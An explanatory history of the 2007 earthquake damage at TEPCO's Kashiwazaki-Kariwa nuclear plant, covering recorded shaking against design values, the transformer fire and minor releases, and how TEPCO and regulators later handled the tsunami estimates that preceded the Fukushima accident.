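# The 2007 earthquake damage at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant as a warning before Fukushima

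## What the July 2007 earthquake did to the plant

On 16 July 2007 an earthquake off the west coast of Japan shook the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant far harder than its designers had assumed. The reactors shut down as they should, and too little radioactive material escaped to affect anyone's health. The event has a place in the history of nuclear safety because less than four years later a tsunami exceeded the design assumptions at Fukushima Daiichi, another plant of the same company. A week after the 2007 earthquake, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Tokyo group that opposes nuclear power, wrote "This one was just a warning" in *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Earthquake Japan's Nuclear Safety Shaken to the Roots* (2007).

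The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011 with a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's northeastern coast. The earthquake damaged the power lines to the site (NucNet, *IAEA Fukushima Report*, 2015), and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup power equipment. Without electricity, the operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026). Kashiwazaki-Kariwa closed in the nationwide shutdown that followed, and its Unit 6 did not restart until 2026.

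Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned both plants. Until 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated them, applying guidelines written by a separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC). The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, remarked in its 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that it was not always clear under this division where authority lay.

No plant can withstand everything, so engineers settle on a design basis, the set of conditions, such as a given strength of shaking or height of flood, that the plant must survive. For earthquakes the relevant part is the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking assumed in the design. Japan's older rules had two levels of it. S1 was the "maximum design earthquake". S2 was a larger "extreme" one which, by CNIC's account, planners thought impossible in reality and included to be on the safe side.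 (The NSC had revised these rules in September 2006, and checks of existing plants against the new ones were still under way.)

### The shaking

The earthquake struck at 10:13 a.m., with its epicentre about 16 km north of the site. Its moment magnitude was 6.6, or 6.8 on the Japan Meteorological Agency scale. CNIC reported eleven deaths in the region. Three of the plant's seven reactors, Units 3, 4 and 7, were running at full power. Unit 2 was starting up, and Units 1, 5 and 6 were shut down for planned outages.

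The designers had allowed for a slightly bigger earthquake. According to CNIC, S2 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was based on a magnitude 6.9 earthquake on a fault 20 km away. The 2007 earthquake came from a different fault, which the design surveys had left out. Magnitude describes an earthquake at its source, but a building has to survive the acceleration of the ground beneath it, which depends heavily on where the fault is and what kind of ground lies in between.

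Engineers measure that acceleration in gal. One gal is 0.01 metres per second squared, so gravity is about 980 gal. Readings vary with location on the site. In an aftershock that afternoon, instruments in open ground registered 298 gal, while those on the base mat, the thick concrete slab under a reactor building, registered 60. During the main shock, the surface soil came close to 1,000 gal. The design calculations use shaking at the base mat as their input, so readings taken there are the fair ones to compare with the design values.

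*Niigata-Chuetsu-Oki Earthquake in Japan*, from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, gives the two sets of figures side by side. The ratios below come from those figures.

| Unit | North–south, recorded / design (gal) | East–west, recorded / design (gal) | East–west ratio | Vertical, recorded (gal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 / 274 | 680 / 273 | 2.5 | 408 |
| 2 | 304 / 167 | 606 / 167 | 3.6 | 282 |
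| 3 | 308 / 192 | 384 / 193 | 2.0 | 311 |
| 4 | 310 / 193 | 492 / 194 | 2.5 | 337 |
| 5 | 277 / 249 | 442 / 254 | 1.7 | 205 |
| 6 | 271 / 263 | 322 / 263 | 1.2 | 488 |
| 7 | 267 / 263 | 356 / 263 | 1.4 | 355 |

CNIC highlighted the east–west reading at Unit 1, where the base mat reached 680 gal, about 2.5 times the design value of 273. That was the highest reading, but Unit 2 exceeded its design value by a larger factor, 3.6. Every horizontal reading at every unit exceeded its design value, though the north–south reading at Unit 7 did so by only a percent or two. For vertical motion, the designers had used a single value of 235 gal, applied as a static load, and only Unit 5 stayed below it.

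Units 1 to 4 shook harder than Units 5 to 7, which stand about a kilometre and a half away on the same site. The difference may be partly geological, according to the IAEA's *Preliminary Findings and Lessons Learned from the 16 July 2007 Earthquake* (2007), the report of a six-person mission that visited in August. A comparatively young layer of sediment is more than 300 metres thick under Units 1 to 4 and about 120 metres thick under Units 5 to 7.

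Peak values are a crude measure because a pipe or pump responds mostly to shaking near its own natural frequency. The mission therefore also looked at response spectra, which give the peak response at each frequency, and found that these too exceeded the design levels over a very wide range of frequencies.

These comparisons would have been much poorer without the 30 seismometers that TEPCO added across all seven units in April 2007. It also had 67 older ones, in the buildings of Units 1, 5 and 6 and in the ground. TEPCO's *Summary of the (First) Report on the Analysis of Observed Seismic Data* (2007) acknowledges that aftershocks overwrote the main-shock waveforms on 63 of these, leaving only the peak values. Congested lines had kept the instruments from sending their data to a server in Tokyo. TEPCO already knew of the weakness. A similar loss had occurred at Hokuriku Electric's Shika plant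 in an earthquake that March, and TEPCO's *Observation Record of the Seismic Activity at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station* (2007) mentions a plan to replace the old seismometers in 2007 and 2008. Unit 2, where the shaking exceeded the design value by the most, had none of the older instruments in its buildings, so its figure comes from the seismometers installed three months before the earthquake.

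### What held

After an earthquake, a reactor's chain reaction must stop, water must keep carrying heat away from the fuel, and the radioactive material must stay inside. All three happened at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, apart from two very small radioactive releases.

The plant's sensors shut a reactor down automatically when shaking reaches 120 gal. All four units that were running or starting up shut down this way, and their control rods were fully inserted within the same minute, 10:13. Cooling took longer because fuel keeps giving off heat long after the chain reaction ends. TEPCO's *Operating Data of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station* (2007) lists when each reactor's water fell below 100°C, the point of cold shutdown: 19:40 that evening for Unit 2, 23:07 for Unit 3, 1:15 the next morning for Unit 7 and 6:54 for Unit 4. Unit 4 was last because it shares an auxiliary boiler with Unit 3,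 and the operators had to cool Unit 3 first. At Unit 7, the boiler stopped in the earthquake, so the operators could not remove heat through the condenser as usual. Following their procedures, they released steam through relief valves into a pool of water inside the containment.

The plant was running on electricity from outside, and that supply held even though two 500-kilovolt lines went out of service. Engineers normally assume that a plant loses off-site power once shaking passes about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and the surface shaking here was nearly four times that. The emergency diesel generators never had to start, and all 20 that TEPCO tested in the following days worked.

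The IAEA mission found the safety equipment in better condition than might be expected after such an earthquake, and credited conservative design. But the mission had less than three days inside the plant to inspect its seven units, and nobody had yet examined the reactor vessels, their internals or the fuel.

### Sunken ground, fire and water

By 27 July TEPCO had counted 63 incidents, 15 of them involving radioactive material. Most of the incidents listed in TEPCO's *Plant Status of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station after the Niigata-Chuetsu-Oki Earthquake* involved equipment that the rules did not class as safety-related and so had weaker seismic requirements or none.

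Much of the damage happened because the ground settled unevenly. The safety-related buildings stand on bedrock, or on piles that reach it. Roads, buried pipes and cable ducts ran through softer ground near the surface, which sank and in places liquefied. Where a pipe or duct crossed from the soft ground to a firmly founded structure, the end in the soft ground dropped while the other end stayed in place.

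The fire at Unit 3 started at the transformer that supplied the unit's ordinary equipment. The transformer stayed level, but the foundation of the duct beside it sank, by about 30 cm according to JAIF. According to TEPCO's *Investigation Results on the Causes of the Fire on Station Service Transformer* (2007), the duct came apart at a joint and fell against the electrical terminals, breaking an insulating bushing and causing a short circuit. The broken bushing let oil out, and sparks from the short circuit lit it. An operator saw smoke at 10:15, two minutes after the earthquake.

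TEPCO's own fire crew reached the transformer but could not fight the fire, because the sinking ground had also broken the fire-protection pipes in five places. The code in force did not require those pipes to withstand earthquakes. It did require fire walls, which kept the fire from spreading. The town's fire brigade had to put the fire out, and a 50 cm step in the approach road made the work harder for everyone. The fire burned for nearly two hours, ending at 11:58 according to NISA (2007) and at 12:10 according to TEPCO. The transformer did not affect reactor safety, but the IAEA mission called the loss of the outdoor fire system at Units 1 to 4 "a cause of serious concern". CNIC cited a newspaper survey that found Japan's power companies had made no special provision for fires started by earthquakes. Its exasperation seems fair, given Japan's history of such fires.

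A broken fire pipe also flooded part of Unit 1. Water and soil poured in at ground level through a damaged cable opening, ran down stairwells and gaps in the floors, and collected on the lowest level, about 38 metres underground. TEPCO measured the pool at 40 cm deep and later at 48 cm, and estimated its volume at up to 2,000 cubic metres. The water settled around waste-processing equipment and, as far as JAIF could tell, did not submerge the emergency cooling pumps. The mission was more concerned about flooding at the plant in general, which it thought could have disabled important equipment. The earthquake also loosened the seals on watertight doors protecting cooling systems at Unit 7.

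Some damage was unrelated to the soil. At Unit 4, a rubber joint in the seawater piping split and let 24 cubic metres of seawater into the turbine building. The joint was 13 years old, on a replacement schedule of 10 to 15 years. Work platforms fell onto the spent fuel racks in the pools of Units 4 and 7 but did not damage the fuel. In the Unit 6 control room, a falling light fixture injured an operator's shoulder.

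### The two releases

Spent fuel sits in deep open pools near the top of each reactor building, and the earthquake sloshed water from the pools onto the floor at all seven units. At Unit 6, some of this water filled a cable channel and leaked through a badly sealed opening into a part of the building where nobody expected radioactivity. It then dripped down to a drainage pit, and a pump discharged it into the sea with the ordinary waste water. The leaked water totalled 1.2 cubic metres and contained about 90,000 becquerels (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). JAIF gives the resulting dose to a member of the public as 2 × 10⁻⁹ millisieverts, against a legal limit of 1 millisievert a year.

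The second release was larger, about 400 million becquerels, and went into the air through the Unit 7 stack. Steam normally seals the gap around the turbine shaft, and a fan draws off the surplus. When the boiler stopped, the sealing steam stopped too, but an operator switched the fan off late, and it pulled iodine and other material out of the condenser. TEPCO found the release in a routine weekly measurement the next day and still detected iodine on 18 July. The dose was about 2 × 10⁻⁷ millisieverts, one five-millionth of the annual limit.

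Even the plant's critics did not claim that the leak to the sea was dangerous. They had better grounds to criticize how the water escaped, because water had spilled from pools in earlier earthquakes and TEPCO had still not made sure that the floor beneath the pools was watertight.

Criticism of TEPCO's reporting also had some basis. Citing the *Asahi* newspaper, CNIC says workers found the puddle at Unit 6 at about 12:50 and had a positive test for radioactivity within an hour and a half. They doubted the result because that area was supposed to be free of contamination, so they took new samples and ran the analysis twice more. TEPCO told the authorities at 18:52 according to the IAEA mission, or at about 20:30 according to CNIC. The company first reported the radioactivity as 60,000 becquerels and later had to raise the figure. It also first reported 100 toppled drums of low-level waste,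 but the count later rose to 400, about 40 of them with their lids off.

IEEE Spectrum (2007) reported TEPCO's explanation that too many things had gone wrong at once for its staff to handle. The mission's findings support this, because staff from different units normally help each other after an unplanned shutdown, and that day every unit had its own problems. Eight years later, the IAEA listed the weaknesses behind the Fukushima accident, including that nobody had considered a crisis at several reactors of one plant at the same time.

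TEPCO hoped to finish repairs and checks by the end of August. The industry minister ordered the reactors to stay shut until their safety was assured, and the mayor of Kashiwazaki did the same under fire-safety law.

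## How the event was read at the time and since

No one seriously disputed that the shaking had far exceeded the design values and that the reactors had still shut down safely. People who gave more weight to the safe shutdown concluded that the plant had generous safety margins, while those who gave more weight to the shaking concluded that Japan could not reliably estimate how hard its nuclear plants might shake. Both groups had good evidence, much of it from the same IAEA missions.

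### Why the margins held

A nuclear plant can withstand stronger shaking than it was designed for. Engineers start from an estimate of ground motion, calculate how the building will move at each floor, and then choose walls, pipes and supports strong enough for those movements. They tend to err on the strong side at every step, and the allowances multiply. If three steps each carried an allowance of 1.5, for example, the plant could take about 3.4 times the shaking its designers started from. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the designers' estimate of ground motion was too low, but the IAEA mission of August 2007 thought their caution at later stages had probably made up for it.

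Part of that caution came from the building code. Japanese engineers also had to design nuclear buildings to withstand a steady sideways force, set at a multiple of the code's ordinary figure. The mission noted that this requirement, rather than S2, often determined how strong a building had to be. In those cases, an error in S2 mattered less.

More surprisingly, the mission found that the peak accelerations on each floor inside the buildings differed very little from those the designers had calculated for S2, although the base mats had shaken up to 3.6 times harder than S2. A building normally amplifies the motion of its base, so the two results could both be right if the designers had overestimated the amplification. For example, if they assumed 200 gal at the base mat and calculated 600 gal on an upper floor, they expected the building to amplify the motion 3 times. If the base mat actually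 reached 400 gal but the building amplified the motion only 1.5 times, the upper floor would still reach 600 gal.

This reflects well on the buildings, but it also means the test was less severe than the base mat readings suggest. Much of the equipment on those floors experienced roughly the shaking its designers had planned for, rather than two or three times as much.

Later inspections supported the August mission's favourable impression. A twelve-member team returned in January 2008, and the IAEA reported no significant damage to the parts of the plant important to safety. After a third visit that December, the IAEA again confirmed that the plant had performed safely. Some doubt remained about hidden damage. The August mission had warned that a component might work normally but still fail in an accident, and the second team found no international rules or experience for judging the effects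 of such an earthquake precisely. The earthquake also did not test some of the plant's defences, including the emergency diesel generators.

### Why critics blamed the hazard estimate

By the time of the third mission, specialists had agreed on why the ground had shaken so hard. The IAEA reported that new calculations put the hazard at the site much higher than both the original design level and the July 2007 earthquake the plant had survived.

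TEPCO might have found the fault responsible for the earthquake decades earlier. Its sonic surveys between 1979 and 1985 detected four small faults off the coast, which the company judged inactive or unimportant. Within days of the earthquake, Takashi Nakata of the Hiroshima Institute of Technology and Yasuhiro Suzuki of Nagoya University re-examined the data in TEPCO's licence application. According to CNIC, they concluded that three of the four were a single fault, 36 km long and probably active.

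Before the earthquake, local residents backed by scientists had argued in court that an active fault lay next to the site. The Tokyo High Court ruled against them in 2005. Jeff Kingston, a scholar of Japan, wrote in a 2017 column for The Japan Times that in 2007 "Mother Nature overruled the judge". He does not say whether the residents' fault was the one that moved.

The Kobe University seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi (2007), in *Why Worry?*, argued that better surveys would not be enough. Earthquakes of up to about magnitude 7.3, he wrote, can strike where even a perfect survey would find no active fault. Every nuclear plant in Japan should therefore withstand the shaking from an earthquake of that size, which he put at roughly 1,000 gal. By his account, the guideline revised in 2006 required only about 450. He had sat on the expert panel that drafted it, and resigned in protest over this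 point in August 2006, when the work was nearly finished. (He also set a recorded 993 gal at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa against a design value of 450. Those are not base mat figures, since no base mat went above 680.)

Ishibashi wrote that if the earthquake had been magnitude 7.5, with a focus closer to the plant and all seven reactors running, Japan could have had a *genpatsu-shinsai*, a combined earthquake and nuclear disaster in which each makes the other worse. He said that the damage had proved him right. The damage did support his view that the industry underestimated earthquakes, but the safe shutdown is some evidence against his other claim, that the plants were fundamentally vulnerable. The 2007 fault was also not a good example of one that no survey could find, if Nakata and Suzuki had read TEPCO's data correctly.

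The authorities did not take up his proposal. A senior NISA official said after the earthquake that there would be no new review of the guidelines for the time being. Ishibashi objected that this was for the NSC to decide, and that the NSC was supposed to be independent. Cost may also have been a factor. CNIC reprinted a trade newsletter's account in which an official, recalling the 2006 discussions, said that existing plants would need a lot of upgrading above a magnitude of about 6.7, and that at 7.0 the cost could be prohibitive for some of them.

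The critics' best evidence came from other plants. The IAEA mission mentioned that earthquakes had exceeded the design levels at two other Japanese plants in the previous two years, Onagawa in August 2005 and Shika in March 2007. Planners had regarded S2 as practically impossible, yet Japan had three such events in two years, including the one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Even if the yearly chance at any one site had been as high as 1 in 1,000, the expected number across twenty sites (more than Japan had) would have been 0.04 in two years.

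Numbers like these point to a flaw in the general method as well as in one company's survey. The mission explained that until about ten years earlier, few instruments had been close to the epicentre of a strong earthquake, so engineers had to extrapolate the formulas for how shaking weakens with distance. Newer, denser networks had since recorded stronger shaking near the source than those formulas predicted. That August, The Japan Times' editorial *IAEA team's visit to nuclear plant* (2007) also questioned the 2006 guidelines.

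### What the good outcome was evidence of

Anyone who trusted the safety margins could cite the same three earthquakes, because none of them damaged safety equipment at Onagawa or Shika, and the equipment at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had no visible damage. The disagreement is about what that record shows.

The risk from any hazard is roughly the chance that it exceeds the plant's design basis, multiplied by the chance that the plant then fails. The earthquakes of 2005 to 2007 were a reason to think that earthquakes would exceed the design basis more often than had been assumed, but that plants were less likely to fail when this happened. It is hard to say which change was larger, so it is unclear whether a well-informed observer should have become more or less worried about earthquakes.

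The warning about underestimated hazards applies at least partly to tsunamis. Most tsunamis come from undersea earthquakes, so planners who underestimate the earthquakes will underestimate the waves too. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, trace the low tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi to simulations that assumed a considerably smaller earthquake than the one that came. The reassuring evidence about safety margins hardly applies to tsunamis, because thick walls and strong pipe supports do not keep electrical equipment dry.

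Even for earthquakes, the IAEA's August mission went rather far in questioning the usual assumption that a plant loses outside power once shaking exceeds a quarter of gravity. The weak point is usually the transformer substation, which can fail even when the power stations and lines survive. The mission acknowledged that many observations over the decades had confirmed the assumption. But because Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had kept its outside power, the mission suggested that the assumption "may be conservative" in countries like Japan, where electrical facilities have relatively advanced seismic design. It added that detailed evaluations might justify a higher threshold at other plants.

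The IAEA mission properly hedged its suggestion about external power, but one success is weak evidence against decades of failures, especially since two of the site's lines had gone out of service. Acton and Hibbs recount that the earthquake on 11 March 2011 destroyed all six external lines to Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA's suggestion did no harm there because the plant's emergency diesels started. Plants need diesels for this situation, and assuming the grid will fail keeps engineers' attention on them.

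### Shaking and flooding

The 2011 earthquake also tested the margins against shaking again, and they appear to have been sufficient. The shaking exceeded the design basis at Units 2, 3 and 5 of Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO and NISA stated that the shaking damaged no critical safety equipment, though Acton and Hibbs caution that nobody can verify this conclusively. Cooling appeared to work normally at Units 2 and 3 until the tsunami arrived, about 45 minutes after the earthquake.

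The water then knocked out eleven of the twelve emergency diesel generators in service. Most of them needed seawater for cooling, and the tsunami had destroyed the seawater pumps. The tsunami also flooded the batteries at Units 1 and 2 and the distribution equipment through which workers might have connected an outside power supply. Even with power, the emergency cooling systems could not have disposed of the heat without the seawater pumps.

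Flooding can cause what engineers call a cliff-edge effect, a sharp jump in damage once a hazard slightly exceeds a threshold. Shaking tends to cause damage more gradually. Steel bends before it breaks, and a bent support may still hold up a pipe. But a switchboard that works just above the waterline fails once it is submerged. Water also reaches everything at the same level at about the same time, so a spare machine beside the first is little help. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Unit 2 came through 3.6 times its design acceleration, while a wave a little over twice the design height was enough for a disaster at Fukushima Daiichi.

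The contrast has exceptions. The IAEA mission pointed out that the bolts and plates that anchor equipment to the floor often fail suddenly in an earthquake. A plant can also have a margin against flooding if its owner puts the diesel generators and batteries on higher ground or in watertight rooms. But the owner has to plan for flooding specifically, because caution about earthquakes does not provide that margin.

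The 2007 earthquake provided some evidence about flooding, since water from a fire pipe reached the lowest floor of Unit 1. The mission also stressed that an earthquake can break many similar things at once, as this one had broken the same kind of light fitting in two control rooms and the ducts to five exhaust stacks. A reader looking for weaknesses to a tsunami would have learned more from these failures than from the safe shutdown.

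### Do people treat near misses as successes?

Psychologists have some evidence that people judge decisions by their outcomes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In its first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure.

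Dillon and Tinsley then studied how near misses affect people's later choices. In one experiment, according to their supplement, all participants saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph describing near misses. Across this second set of studies, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more readily. The danger felt smaller to them, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

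The first result fits outcome bias, the well-known tendency to think better of a decision when it happens to turn out well. The classic experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people judging medical decisions and again found the bias (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

The second result is less secure. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people buy and sell insurance against a roulette wheel for real money. One field in 18 brought a loss, and a near-loss meant the wheel stopped on a field next to it. Near-losses made no significant difference when participants valued the insurance individually. When they traded in a market, buyers became more cautious after a near-loss, offering about 0.26 units more for insurance with a fair price of 1. Heinrich and colleagues point out that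 the earlier studies used hypothetical scenarios, although the supplement shows that Dillon and Tinsley described payoffs to their student participants. A bigger difference here is that everyone at the roulette wheel knew the exact odds, while the odds at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa were in dispute.

Visible harm also seems to affect how people respond to a near miss. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later experiment about hurricanes, in which people who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard about none. A near miss with obvious bad consequences did not have this effect. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, television audiences saw a burning transformer, while engineers saw intact reactors. The experiment suggests that the engineers were more likely to become complacent.

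It is unclear whether 2007 was a near miss in Dillon and Tinsley's sense, because that depends on how much of the good outcome was luck. The IAEA missions credited the design. Kingston recounts in The Japan Times that the plant's manager told the broadcaster NHK it was very lucky everything had worked, especially as the door of the control centre had jammed and nobody could get in. Operators were at work in the reactor control rooms, so Kingston goes too far in concluding that nobody could have managed a crisis, but staff did have to improvise a command post in the car park with whiteboards and mobile phones.

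If the margins were deliberate, counting the shutdown as a success was not a bias. But it would have been a mistake to feel safer about hazards those margins did not cover. The experiments make it plausible that TEPCO's managers felt that way after 2007, but how people judge a short scenario is weak evidence of how a power company and its regulator think. What TEPCO and NISA did next is better evidence.

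## What TEPCO and the regulators did about earthquake and tsunami risk

TEPCO and NISA worked hard after July 2007, almost entirely on shaking and fire. Tsunamis were also on the agenda because of a guideline that the NSC had revised ten months before the earthquake. But they came last, and the extra work on shaking delayed the tsunami work further.

### The 2006 guideline

The September 2006 guideline replaced S1 and S2 with a single design basis ground motion, Ss. It also introduced Japan's first explicit tsunami safety requirement, that a plant's safety functions survive any tsunami "which could be appropriately postulated to occur even if rarely", in the translation that Acton and Hibbs quote. The clause did not specify a height, a probability or a method of calculation. In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), TEPCO fairly complained that nobody had explained which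 tsunamis fit this description.

The drafting panel had worked for five years with several seismologists but no tsunami specialist. The NSC had assumed that seismologists could cover tsunamis, according to the government Investigation Committee's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* (2011).

NISA then told the power companies to re-examine their existing plants against the new guideline, a review that became known as the back-check. Each company had to survey the geology around its sites, choose a value for Ss, and show in an interim report that the reactor building and main safety equipment could withstand it. The final report would cover the remaining equipment, the stability of the ground, and tsunamis, so a company could spend years on the back-check before it had to address tsunamis.

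Another weakness, Acton and Hibbs point out, was that owners did not have to strengthen a plant that already met the new value of Ss, so a higher estimate of the hazard just reduced its safety margin. Equipment that can withstand 900 gal, for example, has a margin of 2 against an estimate of 450 gal but only 1.5 against 600.

### What changed after 2007

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa stayed shut for almost two years. Unit 7 restarted first, in May 2009, and Units 2, 3 and 4 were still idle in March 2011. TEPCO strengthened the plant and set up a restoration centre at its head office. The centre was also responsible for applying the lessons at Fukushima.

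For Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO set Ss at 600 gal. It had originally designed the plant's important buildings for 180 gal at the base mat, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Ss applies to a notional bedrock surface far below the buildings. The new figure was only partly a response to the 2007 earthquake. The back-check had already begun, and the earthquake led TEPCO to add geological surveys. The estimate was good. On 11 March 2011, the highest base mat reading at the plant was 550 gal, and the bedrock motion TEPCO calculated from its records was roughly equal to Ss.

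TEPCO also acted on the transformer fire. By February 2008 it had fire engines at all its nuclear plants, and it added stronger fire pipes and inlets through which the engines could feed water into the buildings. TEPCO built an emergency centre at each Fukushima plant, on bearings that isolate the building from earthquakes. In March 2011 the staff of Fukushima Daiichi ran their response from the plant's emergency centre and used the fire engines to pump water into the reactors.

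Nobody had bought the fire engines to inject water into a reactor. Some staff knew the engines could do this, but TEPCO never put it into its accident plans. At about 17:12 on 11 March, the site superintendent told his staff to consider it, but no team thought the instruction was meant for them. Contractors normally drove the engines, and no TEPCO employee on site could operate them. The first water went into a reactor about 11 hours after the superintendent's instruction.

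The response to the 2007 earthquake also delayed work on tsunamis. TEPCO's interim report for Fukushima Daiichi, submitted in March 2008, left tsunamis to the final report. In September 2008 NISA issued further instructions based on the 2007 earthquake, which required more surveys when every power company was competing for the same specialists. That December TEPCO postponed the final report without setting a new date. Two years later, its internal schedule placed the final reports between fiscal 2011 and about 2015.

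### Tsunami estimates before 2008

TEPCO built Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 m, the height that the 1960 Chilean tsunami reached at a nearby port. It put the seawater pumps on ground 4 m above the local datum (about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay) and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 m. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants, and TEPCO's estimate rose to 5.7 m. The company raised the pumps by 20 cm and sealed some openings in the buildings. NISA received the new estimate but gave no specific instructions.

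The society's method relied on tsunamis with dependable written records, which go back only 300 or 400 years. In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a forecast that did not depend on such records. It warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima where no large one was on record. That same year TEPCO turned down a request from NISA to simulate a powerful tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, according to a former NISA official's written testimony (The Japan Times, 2018).

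TEPCO did not calculate what the forecast meant for the plant until 2008. It later explained that the headquarters had not provided a source model (the description of a fault's position, size and slip needed to simulate a tsunami). It added that the government's disaster planners had also left such an earthquake out in 2006. In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Discussion With TEPCO About Carnegie's Fukushima Paper* (2012), Acton and Hibbs reply that TEPCO could have made its own source model, as it eventually did.

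After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India, NISA formed a study group in 2006 that the power companies attended. The group concluded that water standing one metre above ground level would enter the buildings and disable much of the electrical equipment. It did not assess how likely such a flood was. NISA orally asked the companies to consider larger margins for their pumps, and the request reached Ichiro Takekuro, TEPCO's chief nuclear officer.

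### The 15.7 m calculation

Around December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers decided that the back-check would have to include the 2002 forecast. Kazuhiko Yamashita, who headed the restoration centre, later testified that senior executives accepted a forecast of 7.7 m at a meeting in February 2008 and gave instructions for a 10 m seawall. One of those executives, Sakae Muto, denied that they had discussed tsunami measures for Fukushima at the meeting (The Diplomat, 2018).

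The estimate then doubled when a TEPCO subsidiary took the source model of a magnitude 8.3 earthquake that struck further north in 1896, moved it to the trench off Fukushima, and simulated the waves. The Mainichi's *Putting tsunami countermeasures on hold at Fukushima nuke plant ‘natural’* (2018) dates the result to March 2008.

| Date | Height (m) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 | 1960 tsunami from Chile |
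| 2002 | 5.7 | Civil engineers' method |
| Spring 2008 | 8.4–10.2 at the water intakes, up to 15.7 south of Units 1–4 | Trial calculation from the 2002 forecast |
| December 2008 | 7.8–8.9 at the water intakes | Trial calculation of a repeat of the 869 tsunami |
| 2009 | 6.1 | Civil engineers' method with new seabed data |
| 11 March 2011 | About 13 at the shore, mostly 11.5–15.5 around Units 1–4 | Actual tsunami |

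If the sea rose to 5.7 or 6.1 m, as officially estimated, it would cover the ground around the pumps but stay about 4 m below the main buildings. At 15.7 m, the water around those buildings would be nearly 6 m deep. In 2011 it was mostly between 1.5 and 5.5 m deep.

The civil engineers presented the result to Muto, then deputy chief nuclear officer, in June 2008 and again on 31 July. They suggested a seawall on the site and an offshore breakwater, which would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. They acknowledged that the breakwater might reflect larger waves towards neighbouring towns. Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast, and to keep using the existing estimate in the meantime. TEPCO made the formal request eleven months later.

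Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart" at this decision, according to the trial records reported in *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026). Takao's manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw it as buying time. Muto rejected that description in court and said the data behind the forecast had low credibility (The Japan Times, 2018).

Takao, one of the engineers, countered that TEPCO was already designing for earthquakes about as rare as a tsunami above 10 m, which the company estimated had a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 100,000. If so, it had no obvious reason to treat tsunamis more leniently. A tsunami higher than the official estimate was far more likely, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000, or nearly 4 per cent over forty years. Yamashita admitted to prosecutors that management had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

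TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* lists the calculation that gave waves of about 15 m separately from a simulated repeat of an earthquake in the year 869, whose tsunami had left sand deposits far inland to the north. The 869 calculation gave lower waves, though still well above the official estimate, and was harder to dismiss as hypothetical because that tsunami had happened. In their 2012 paper, Acton and Hibbs attribute the 15 m figure to the 869 simulation, but they describe the two calculations separately in their later exchange with the company.

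### From June 2009 to March 2011

On 24 June 2009 a NISA working group met to review TEPCO's interim report. Yukinobu Okamura (spelled "Okumura" in TEPCO's translation), of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, asked why the report did not mention the 869 earthquake. TEPCO addressed only shaking, saying that another earthquake already represented that hazard. When Okamura persisted, NISA replied that tsunamis were a matter for the final report, which no longer had a due date.

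That August and September, TEPCO showed NISA its calculation for the 869 tsunami. Acton and Hibbs originally claimed that NISA heard of the 2008 results only in March 2011, so they were right about the 15.7 m figure but wrong about the 869 calculation. NISA held that the basic back-check did not have to include the 869 tsunami.

Over the following winter, TEPCO looked for traces of the 869 tsunami along the Fukushima coast. It found deposits up to 4 m above sea level in the north of the prefecture and none in the south, and concluded that the model of the tsunami's source needed more research. Acton and Hibbs considered the deposits about 15 km north of the plant a clear warning. Their interpretation seems better, because the lack of deposits further south is weak evidence that the plant was safe.

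In February 2011 NISA allowed Unit 1 to run for another ten years without reassessing its tsunami safety. On 3 March TEPCO asked officials preparing a new edition of the 2002 forecast to change wording that suggested repeated earthquakes like the one in 869. On 7 March, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7 m result. NISA said it might have to issue some kind of directive but did not call for immediate measures.

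### Why TEPCO waited

Preoccupation with shaking explains much of the delay, but not the decision of 31 July 2008, which Muto made with the tsunami estimate in front of him. In July 2009 Sakai's group wanted a team from several departments to plan tsunami measures. The manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment asked Sakai if it was really possible to bring already busy manufacturers a problem with no settled water level. The level was unsettled because Muto had sent the question out for study. The civil engineers also had little access to senior managers, most of whom were reactor specialists. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet superiors in the smoking room.

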